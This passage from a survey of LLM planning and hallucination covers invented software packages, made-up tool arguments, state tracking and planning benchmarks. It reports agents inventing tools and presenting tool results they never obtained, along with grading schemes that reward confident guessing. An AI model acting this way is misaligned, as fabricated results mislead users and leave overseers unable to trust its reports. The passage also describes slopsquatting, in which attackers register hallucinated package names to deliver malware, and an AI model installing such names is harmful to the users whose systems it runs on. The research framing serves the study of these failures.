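Software packages allow a cleaner measurement. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, so anyone can check whether a name is registered. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist at the time.

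Churilov reused the questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The average hallucination rate in that study was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the newer test, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap has closed. But the lowest rate has hardly changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier study to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026, although models became much better at programming in between.

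These models answered without looking anything up, so an agent that can search the registry might avoid most of the errors. The rates also depend on what counts as an invented package. In Python, a package's name can differ from the name code uses to import it, and Churilov at first counted some correct import names as invented packages. Correcting this and checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

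All five models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which differ from a real package's name by one character. Attackers can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. This seems uncommon so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were on a registry about six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

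Checking that a package exists before installing it isn't enough to catch an invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names that small local models invented already exist on the Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes or as packages that someone registered to occupy the name. In those cases, the check succeeds and the agent installs the wrong package.

### Made-up arguments

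A made-up argument can pass a look-up in the same way. Madrid, for example, would pass because it is a real city with a real airport. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how much damage one wrong argument does to agents using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. A program intercepted the first tool call in a run and replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right form, such as Manchester for London. Gurram compared this run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

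Across 1,085 such pairs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the pairs where every call in the altered run went through without an error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In more than half of the tasks that changed from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

The error rate without any interference is high partly because the prompt didn't tell the models what format each tool's arguments should have. The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini. However, the test may understate the problem in one respect. An agent that had asked about London and received a result for Manchester could have noticed the mismatch. If the agent had made up "Manchester" itself, the result would have matched its request.

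Agents can also invent tool results. Gurram's agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because the harness ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the model had requested a tool alongside it.

### Does reasoning training raise the rate?

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that small open reasoning models failed to notice when a tool was missing, even though such models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The researchers wrote requests that depended on 296 tools and then withheld the tools. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second model judged whether the answer invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

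Yin and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other called tools directly:

| Model | Hallucination rate with no tool | Hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
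| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the version that reasoned also learned much more from its training, as its higher score shows.

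Turning on reasoning in an already trained model had a smaller effect. With no tool available, the hallucination rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% in Qwen3-32B. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8% in Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% in Qwen3-32B.

In the test without tools, the requests named the missing tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool". *Importing Phantoms* (2025), a study of invented packages, calls hallucinations induced when the prompt itself asks for something that doesn't exist, and separates them from natural ones. The test therefore measures induced hallucination, and its rates are weak evidence of how often an agent with a full list of tools would invent another.

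Evidence from other settings is mixed on whether reasoning models hallucinate less. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), where agents operated a computer through screenshots and tools, a reasoning model invented no tool names in 309 tasks, while its non-reasoning counterpart invented 97. But all 97 came from two tasks, so this is weak evidence of a general difference. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on things that don't exist and found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. However, a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the rate, and one model did better at medium effort than at low.

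*HalluWorld* (2026) may explain the disagreement. Extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what it had been shown, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that careful rereading helps when the answer is in the text, while predicting what will happen next gives the model more chances to invent intermediate states. Checking whether a tool is on a list resembles answering from the text, and planning several bookings ahead resembles predicting what will happen next. None of these studies tested that distinction on whole plans, and Churilov did not vary reasoning effort.

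Yin and colleagues also tried to lower the rate in a model trained to reason before using tools. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate when it had no tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest answers lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. A harness can refuse every call to an unlisted tool, but it would not stop a model that also invents the tool's output and puts it in the answer.

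## Why do language models write steps that cannot be carried out?

Even when a prompt for the conference trip lists every action with its preconditions, an LLM may book the taxi before the hotel. Researchers have offered four main explanations: training rewards likely text, and a likely step may be impossible; the model must track a changing situation without an explicit transition model; planning is computationally hard; and LLMs may recall plans that resemble the request instead of working out a new one. These explanations are compatible. Some account for how often models make errors, and others for why nothing rules an error out.

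### Likely text and valid text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the text in a very large collection. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible text, and a text can be likely without being right. People usually describe a trip in the order they travel, with the flight first, then the taxi, then the hotel. A model may therefore list the bookings for the conference trip in that order, which fails because the taxi firm needs the hotel's address.

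Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that base models will make some kinds of error even if everything in their training data is correct. The proof compares writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. It divides all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The generation error rate, err, is the probability that the model writes a text from E. In the judging task, half the examples come from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. A base model can act as the judge if a program counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of examples that this judge gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". An inequality links the two rates:

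err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the judge gets 10% of the examples wrong and δ is zero, the model must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. Birthdays are hard to judge because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had already linked errors on such facts to how rare the facts are. If 20%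 of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

The inequality gives a weaker lower bound on errors for a short plan. The three bookings in the conference trip have two valid orders and four invalid ones, so |V|/|E| is 0.5, and the inequality implies errors only if the judge gets more than a quarter of the examples wrong. Preconditions, unlike birthdays, follow rules that a model can learn, so better models can lower err_iiv, and the theorem sets no fixed minimum for planning errors. The theorem also covers only errors that are visible from the prompt and response together. If a plan books a room in a hotel that has just sold out, neither the prompt nor the response shows the error.

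### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false statements, but many remain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how people grade models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, in which a model's change to a program must pass a set of tests.

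Suppose the traveller in the conference trip hasn't named a departure city and Madrid has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, an agent that guesses Madrid scores 0.3 on average, and one that stops to say it doesn't know scores 0. If a wrong answer lost one point, the guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and stopping would be better. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty in their instructions. For a chosen confidence level t, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would score better on average than stopping only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

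Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess is still rewarded when the search finds nothing. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a small model invent more tools, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. The account works best for hallucinated steps, where the model lacks a fact and makes one up. It explains less well why a taxi booking is out of order. If the prompt states that the taxi firm needs an address, the model has the information it needs to put the bookings in the right order.

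### Losing track of the state

Lin and colleagues distinguish the true state of the environment, sₜ, from the agent's belief state, bₜ. The agent chooses its action based on bₜ, but what happens next depends on sₜ. If an action's preconditions hold in bₜ but not in sₜ, the agent will attempt a step that cannot be carried out.

Suppose that the agent planned around the €420 fare. That fare has sold out by the time it books, so it pays €600, but it carries on with the balance from its plan:

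| Moment | Money the traveller has | Money in the agent's belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Before any booking | €900 | €900 |
| After the flight | €300 | €480 |
| After the attempt to book the hotel (€360) | €300, because the booking fails | €120 |

An LLM agent might plan to book a hotel that it could afford with €480 but not with the €300 it actually has left, even though the receipt for the €600 it spent may be in its prompt. In a classical planner, a program subtracts the price and stores the new balance. An LLM agent instead relies on what *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) calls an "implicit world model", which is the LLM's own predictions about what each action will change.

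In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether an agent's picture of the world goes wrong before it takes a wrong action. They built three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms, finding a way through locked doors, and calling tools that need the results of earlier calls. After every step, the agent updated a written record of the world, which the researchers compared with the simulator's true state. They counted the record as failed once its average agreement with the true state, over a short window, fell below half.

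In 447 failed runs by two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, the record failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of runs, depending on the task and model. The record and the action failed at the same step in 22% to 26% of runs, and the action failed first in at most 3%. The record typically failed two steps before the action. Its average accuracy fell from 79% to 88% three steps before the first invalid action to 37% to 46% at that action.

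Although the order of events doesn't prove it, the record probably caused the failures, because the part of the agent that chose actions read the record. For the same reason, the result may not apply to an agent that works from its full history. More facts to track also made failure much more common. In the object-moving task, Haiku succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models can handle larger states, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-4o mini reached a state size of about 19 before its success collapsed, while the larger GPT-4o reached about 16.

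In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause. Their prompts describe seven boxes, then changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end by asking what one box contains. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the prompt. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time, though guessing would give about 50%.

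One study of how language models track objects in boxes concludes that the model gathers the relevant mentions all at once when it reaches the question, rather than updating a picture of all the boxes as it reads. When an object is removed from a box, a kind of tag suppresses it everywhere, not only in the box it left. If an LLM agent works in a similar way, it might overlook a hotel room that it had cancelled and then booked again. Nobody has tested that case, and the models in the study were older and answered without writing any reasoning.

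Writing down intermediate results can make up for much of this. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, kept a count, and got the correct answer, 1. Similarly, an agent that writes "€300 left" after booking the flight can read that number when it books the hotel. But a wrong note also stays in the prompt and can cause errors in later steps.

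LLMs can track state internally. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps, and the models learned efficient procedures for doing so. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models didn't do this because the prompts named every object, which allowed a shortcut.

A language model can choose an impossible action even when it can correctly identify what prevents it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on moving through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, with the whole grid visible at every step. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, the researchers asked it separately about the direction it had chosen, and it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

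To measure this mismatch over 3,194 decisions, they estimated the model's beliefs about the current state s from its internal activity. They also inferred from its choices a function g for how much it values each state. The belief-action gap of an action a is

R = max_a′ E[g(γ(s, a′))] − E[g(γ(s, a))]

where γ is the transition model and E is the average over the states that the model might believe it is in. R is zero when the model picks the best action by its own estimated beliefs and values. Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the estimated beliefs became less certain. Reasoning therefore seems to help partly by making better use of information that the model already has. These estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's actions after reasoning in a test on new data.

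### Planning is computationally hard

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a classical planning task has a solution is PSPACE-complete. This means that any problem a program can solve with polynomially growing memory can be quickly translated into a planning problem. A fast method for planning would therefore solve all of these problems quickly, and computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists.

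The difficulty comes from the number of states. With 20 facts that can each be true or false, there are 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and even the shortest plan may be exponentially long. A program can check whether any plan of a million steps leads from one state to another without using much memory. It tries each state as the halfway point, then tests the two halves in the same way. This needs only about 20 levels of halving, so the program stores only about 20 halfway points at once, but trying every possible halfway point can take an enormous amount of time.

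Preconditions are a large part of the problem. Bylander showed that planning can be done in polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, but is PSPACE-complete even when each action is limited to two preconditions and two effects.

Planning with hierarchical task networks (HTNs), the formal counterpart of task decomposition, can be harder still. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) analyses how the difficulty varies with the kinds of task network allowed. In the general case, whether a plan exists is undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly for every problem and always finish. One reason is that a method can contain the task it is meant to break down. For example, a method for "find a cheap fare" could be "check one airline, then find a cheap fare". A program that tries every decomposition will eventually find a plan if there is one,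 but it may search forever if there isn't. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that the question becomes decidable if the planner may also add actions that no method calls for.

These results apply to every planner, not just LLMs, and they describe the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planning systems work well in practice despite the PSPACE result. Hardness also can't explain many of the mistakes LLMs have made. The conference trip has only six possible orders. In Blocksworld, a standard test in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, it always works to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. GPT-4 still solved only 206 of 600 small Blocksworld tasks when it had one example to follow, according to the slides *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati,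 2024).

A classical planner returns no plan when a task is too hard for it, so the user knows it has failed. Corrêa and colleagues gave each classical planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and the best one left 126 of 360 tasks without a plan. When a task is too hard for an LLM, it may instead write out a complete plan with an impossible step in the middle. Computational hardness explains why the LLM didn't find a valid plan, but not why it returned an invalid one, since checking a plan takes no search.

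### Recall or reasoning?

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that LLMs don't plan at all, and describes what they do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, an LLM reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of what it learned. It can therefore produce new combinations, but can't guarantee that they are correct.

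An LLM spends about the same time on every token, whatever the question. Kambhampati points out in his slides that LLMs are therefore "just as fast in guessing answers to undecidable questions" as they are in answering trivial ones. A program that searched for a plan would need longer on a harder task. He adds that asking the model to pause first makes no difference.

Another premise is that planning has two parts. The planner needs knowledge, such as which actions exist and what they require, and it has to assemble that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. Kambhampati grants that LLMs are good at supplying the knowledge. An LLM can easily list what a wedding needs, and the list looks like a finished plan because nobody tries to execute it directly. For the conference trip, an LLM knows that travellers need flights, hotels and taxis. To assemble the plan, it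 also has to notice that the taxi booking depends on the flight and the hotel, and that an expensive flight uses up the money for the hotel.

To separate recall from reasoning, Kambhampati's group changed the names in Blocksworld but kept the rules the same. For instance, "pick up" became "attack". This doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the rules. GPT-4's score fell from 34% to between 2% and 4%, depending on the new names. In a small trial that offered a cash bonus for success, all five people who tried one of the renamed tasks solved it.

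If this argument is right, LLMs should also be poor at checking plans. Kambhampati argues that an LLM guesses whether a plan is valid just as it guesses the plan itself, so checking needn't be easier for it than planning, as it is for a program that searches. In tests by the same group, models that reviewed their own plans accepted some invalid ones and rejected some valid ones, and their results got worse.

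Reasoning models have weakened the first premise because they can write more tokens for a harder problem, though the time per token is still roughly constant. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when they replaced every name with a random string, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536. It still solved 94% as many tasks as it did with the normal names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 97% without outside help on an easier set that also includes renamed tasks.

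Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning to check whether it had recognised familiar puzzles behind the random names, which could have let it retrieve solutions. It regularly identified four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer of those tasks with random names than with the original names. The researchers had also generated all the tasks afresh, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

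Stored plans do not easily explain these results. The model could still be recalling general strategies, such as putting every block on the table, which Gemini often did. But people also recall strategies when they plan, and applying one to a new task requires assembling a plan, which Kambhampati thought LLMs could not do. The names still help somewhat, since even Gemini did slightly worse without them.

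### Frequent errors and missing guarantees

Guessing, poor state tracking and too little computation can all make errors frequent. Developers can reduce guessing by penalising wrong answers in training, improve state tracking by having the agent write down the balance after each booking, and add computation by letting the model reason for longer. No study has measured how much each cause contributes. For inapplicable steps, the most direct evidence points to poor state tracking, because Song and Cai saw errors in the agent's record before they saw errors in its actions. Guessing better explains hallucinated steps, such as a made-up departure city.

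Removing these causes would not produce a guarantee. Suppose a future model writes only one invalid plan in 10,000. It still chooses each step because the step is probable given the text so far, without checking the step's preconditions against a transition model. Nobody could tell from the method alone which plan was invalid. This part of Kambhampati's argument doesn't depend on how well LLMs plan. According to the slides, LLMs accept any planning problem but don't guarantee a correct answer, while classical planners give guarantees but accept only problems that their formal language can express.

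Computational hardness doesn't explain the missing guarantee either. Forward search is sound even though it works on the same PSPACE-complete problem. A badly designed version might run out of time on most tasks, but it would never return an invalid plan.

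## How often are the plans correct when every step is checked?

With a validator, researchers can count valid plans instead of plausible ones. They give a planner a set of tasks, check each plan against the transition model, and count the tasks that have a valid plan, a number they call coverage. Coverage is a success rate and doesn't establish soundness, because it leaves out what the planner returns for the tasks it can't solve.

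### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) is a benchmark that researchers still use. Its tasks resemble those in planning competitions because everyday tasks make it hard to tell whether an LLM is planning or recalling what it has read. In the standard Blocksworld set, the planner rearranges three to five blocks in 2 to 16 steps.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, checked LLMs' plans for such tasks with VAL. GPT-4 produced a valid plan about 12% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of task. It solved 34% of the Blocksworld tasks and 14% of those in Logistics, where the planner delivers packages. GPT-3 solved 1% of the Blocksworld tasks, and further training on 1,000 solved examples raised this only to about 20%. The models used only the actions listed in the prompt, but the invalid plans used them at the wrong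 time or didn't reach the goal.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that progress on PlanBench was surprisingly slow for two years. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that it solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld tasks, while the best ordinary LLM had solved 62.6%. On 110 larger tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the smaller tasks in about 0.12 seconds each, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview.

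The small tasks are now easy for at least one newer model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, while GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49% on the same sets. Another LLM, GPT-5 mini, assigned these scores by judging whether each plan matched a reference answer. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the score for each set varied by 6 to 10 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between the two models. But a judge of this kind may also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference, whereas VAL would accept it.

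### Harder tasks, checked with VAL

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test in a study first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026 to include newer models. The test has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, or kinds of task, from a 2023 planning competition. The domains include running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans for them exceed 1,000 steps.

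Each LLM received the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist reminding it that every action must be applicable. It had no tools and one attempt at each task. The researchers compared the LLMs with three classical planners: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. They also ran every task a second time with the names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

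| Planner | Type | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLM | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | LLM | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | LLM | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM | 20 | 0 |
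| GPT-3.5 | LLM | 0 | 0 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. On the rover tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. All three classical planners solved every lift task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. LLMs did especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, so a high score in one domain may not carry over to another.

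Several of the LLMs' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for the lift. The test accepted any valid plan, even if a shorter one existed. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

LLMs also need far more computing power than classical planners. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically took seconds to solve a task, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Even where an LLM solved as many tasks as a classical planner, it used orders of magnitude more time and energy.

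Gemini 3.1 Pro leads in coverage, but its 245 valid plans are the ones left after VAL rejected the invalid ones. Without VAL, a user who gave Gemini all 360 tasks would have received valid plans for 68% of them, with no way to tell which plans were valid. Scorpion Maidu solved slightly fewer tasks, 65%, but its user could have relied on every plan it returned.

### Scrambled names

The strongest LLMs depend on names much less than their predecessors did. When the names were scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer, while GPT-4.1 solved none.

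A task can be hard for an LLM because it needs many steps or because its names mean nothing to the model. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated these two causes. They measured a task's structural difficulty by the length of its shortest valid plan,

n* = min { |a| : g ⊆ Γ(s₀, a) }

where a is a sequence of actions, |a| is its length, Γ(s₀, a) is the state it produces from the starting state s₀, and g is the set of facts that the goal requires. They then took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. Renaming leaves every precondition and effect as it was, so n* stays the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, attempted all five versions:

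| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Qwen never declined to answer. As the names lost their meaning, more of its plans contained malformed or inapplicable actions. With only 40 tasks, the small rise at the end means little. Even the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly.

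A standard formula from classical planning, which ignores the facts that actions make false, accurately ranked tasks by structural difficulty, measured as the length of the shortest plan (average rank correlation of 0.93). It was less useful for predicting whether the LLM would succeed. In Logistics, Qwen failed nearly every task, regardless of the shortest plan's length.

Like Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reasoning model QwQ-32B writes more when the names are unfamiliar. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), it typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a renamed Blocksworld task, far more than for the ordinary version. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) used a second model to choose names that would confuse the planner, and success fell far below its level with random names. A model can therefore do worse than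 its score on randomly scrambled tasks.

### Planning in advance and acting step by step

The tests above asked for a complete plan, usually from a formal description. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues came closer to the way people use agents by describing 50 tasks in prose. The tasks covered five domains, including moving patients between hospital wards and assigning internet traffic to servers. A hidden PDDL model of each task determined whether each action was applicable. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

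The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all older models without reasoning training. Each attempted every task in nine ways, for 1,800 runs in total. Six of these ways used different styles of prompt to request a complete plan. In the other three, the model worked as an interleaved agent that chose one action at a time. An inapplicable action ended the agent's run.

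When planning in advance, the best setup, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason first, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). The best agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 16 (40%). All four models did worse when they acted step by step.

Acting step by step should never have been harder in this test, because an agent could have copied the plan-first method exactly:

1. It makes four calls for information, which return the goal, the objects, the permitted actions and the current state. Together they contain everything in the plan-first prompt.
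2. It writes the whole plan before taking any action.
3. It carries out the actions in order and then declares the task finished.

The simulated world always starts in the same state, and each action has only one possible outcome, so any plan that passes VAL would also succeed when the agent carries it out. The limit on calls is also high enough. The agent may make max(20, 3L*) calls, where L* is the number of steps in the shortest plan. If the shortest plan has ten steps, the agent may make 30 calls, and the copied method needs 15. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the shortfall comes from the agents, not their environment.

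The agents could also check the current state at any time, which the plan-first models could not. Their instructions warned that an inapplicable action would end the run and advised them to check when unsure. But only 7.3% of their actions followed a state check, and in 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never checked. Inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the agents' runs on solvable tasks.

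Rare checking can't be the whole explanation, since the plan-first models did better without any checks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the agents committed to each action before they had a complete plan. In one of the three agent designs, a second call to the same model reviewed every action before the agent took it. This reviewer saw only the history the agent had seen and could not check the state. Inapplicable actions ended almost as many runs as before.

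### Why the two studies differ

The best scores in the two studies, 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.5% for GPT-4o, differ because of the tasks and don't show that the older model plans better. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o and also lacks reasoning training, solved only 20 of the 360 tasks in the harder test. The prose tasks had shortest plans of 2 to 63 steps, and many of the longer plans repeat a simple pattern. Reasoning training probably explains the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that reasoning models may behave differently in their test. The 40% result is therefore evidence about models from 2024 and doesn't show how a current agent would do.

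The effect of the input's form is less clear. One study used PDDL and the other used prose, but prose doesn't necessarily make planning harder. In the 2023 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 34% on Blocksworld with prose descriptions and only 12.5% with PDDL. The prose in the newer study also spelled out every action's requirements. Both studies probably make planning easier than it is for a booking agent that is told only "Get me to the conference" and has to find out what the taxi firm needs.

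The studies also treat an agent's mistakes differently. In both, one inapplicable step invalidates a plan made in advance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also end an agent's run at its first inapplicable action, because such an action could be unsafe or illegal in a deployed system. Many real tools would simply return an error, however, and an agent can often recover from one, as the agent in *Prefix Executability* usually did. For the conference trip, the strict rule is too harsh for a taxi request that the firm refuses, since the agent can book the hotel and try again.

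### Tests of later models

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro ever larger Blocksworld tasks to find the point at which it stops producing valid plans. They checked the plans with the validator VAL. In one series, the model had to dig a growing number of blocks out of separate towers and stack them. It found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 such blocks. From about 25 blocks onwards, the planner LAMA either failed or returned increasingly wasteful plans.

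Gemini 3 Pro had no such clear limit. It solved about 58% of the series overall, but as tasks grew, it entered what the researchers call a "zone of instability", where it solved some very large tasks and failed others. In that zone, a user can't judge from a task's size whether to trust the plan. Each tower held at most one of the blocks to retrieve, so a simple strategy of dealing with the towers one by one could work. When two of those blocks shared a tower, the success rate stayed about the same, but the valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

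The newest models have reached perfect coverage on at least one kind of task. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven models on 4×4 sliding puzzles, in which the planner puts numbered tiles in order by moving a blank square. Some boards also had blocked squares. Each model wrote its complete plan in one response, without tools, and a program replayed every move. The researchers split coverage, C, into two factors:

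C = R · Q

R is the share of plans that are executable, and Q is the share of executable plans that reach the goal. On the main set of 320 boards, with three attempts at each, the results were:

| Model | R | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
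| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the failed puzzle plans were executable but did not reach the goal. In the prose tasks, 89% of the failed plans contained an inapplicable step. The difference may arise because there is little to keep track of when checking a puzzle move, which is inapplicable only if it takes the blank off the board or into a blocked square.

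The three strongest models also solved a further set of longer puzzles without an error, bringing each model's total to 1,200 valid plans. Cheng and Ling warn that zero observed errors don't establish an error probability of zero. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 1 in 400 chance of failing each puzzle would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 1,200. The selection of boards was also favourable, since each could be solved without moving a tile further from its destination. The plans were inefficient too. On boards that need 40 moves, the shortest solution was on average 63% as long as Astra's. Extra moves do no harm in a puzzle, but an agent that books and cancels rooms on its way to a valid result may have to pay for the extra steps.

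### Recognising impossible tasks

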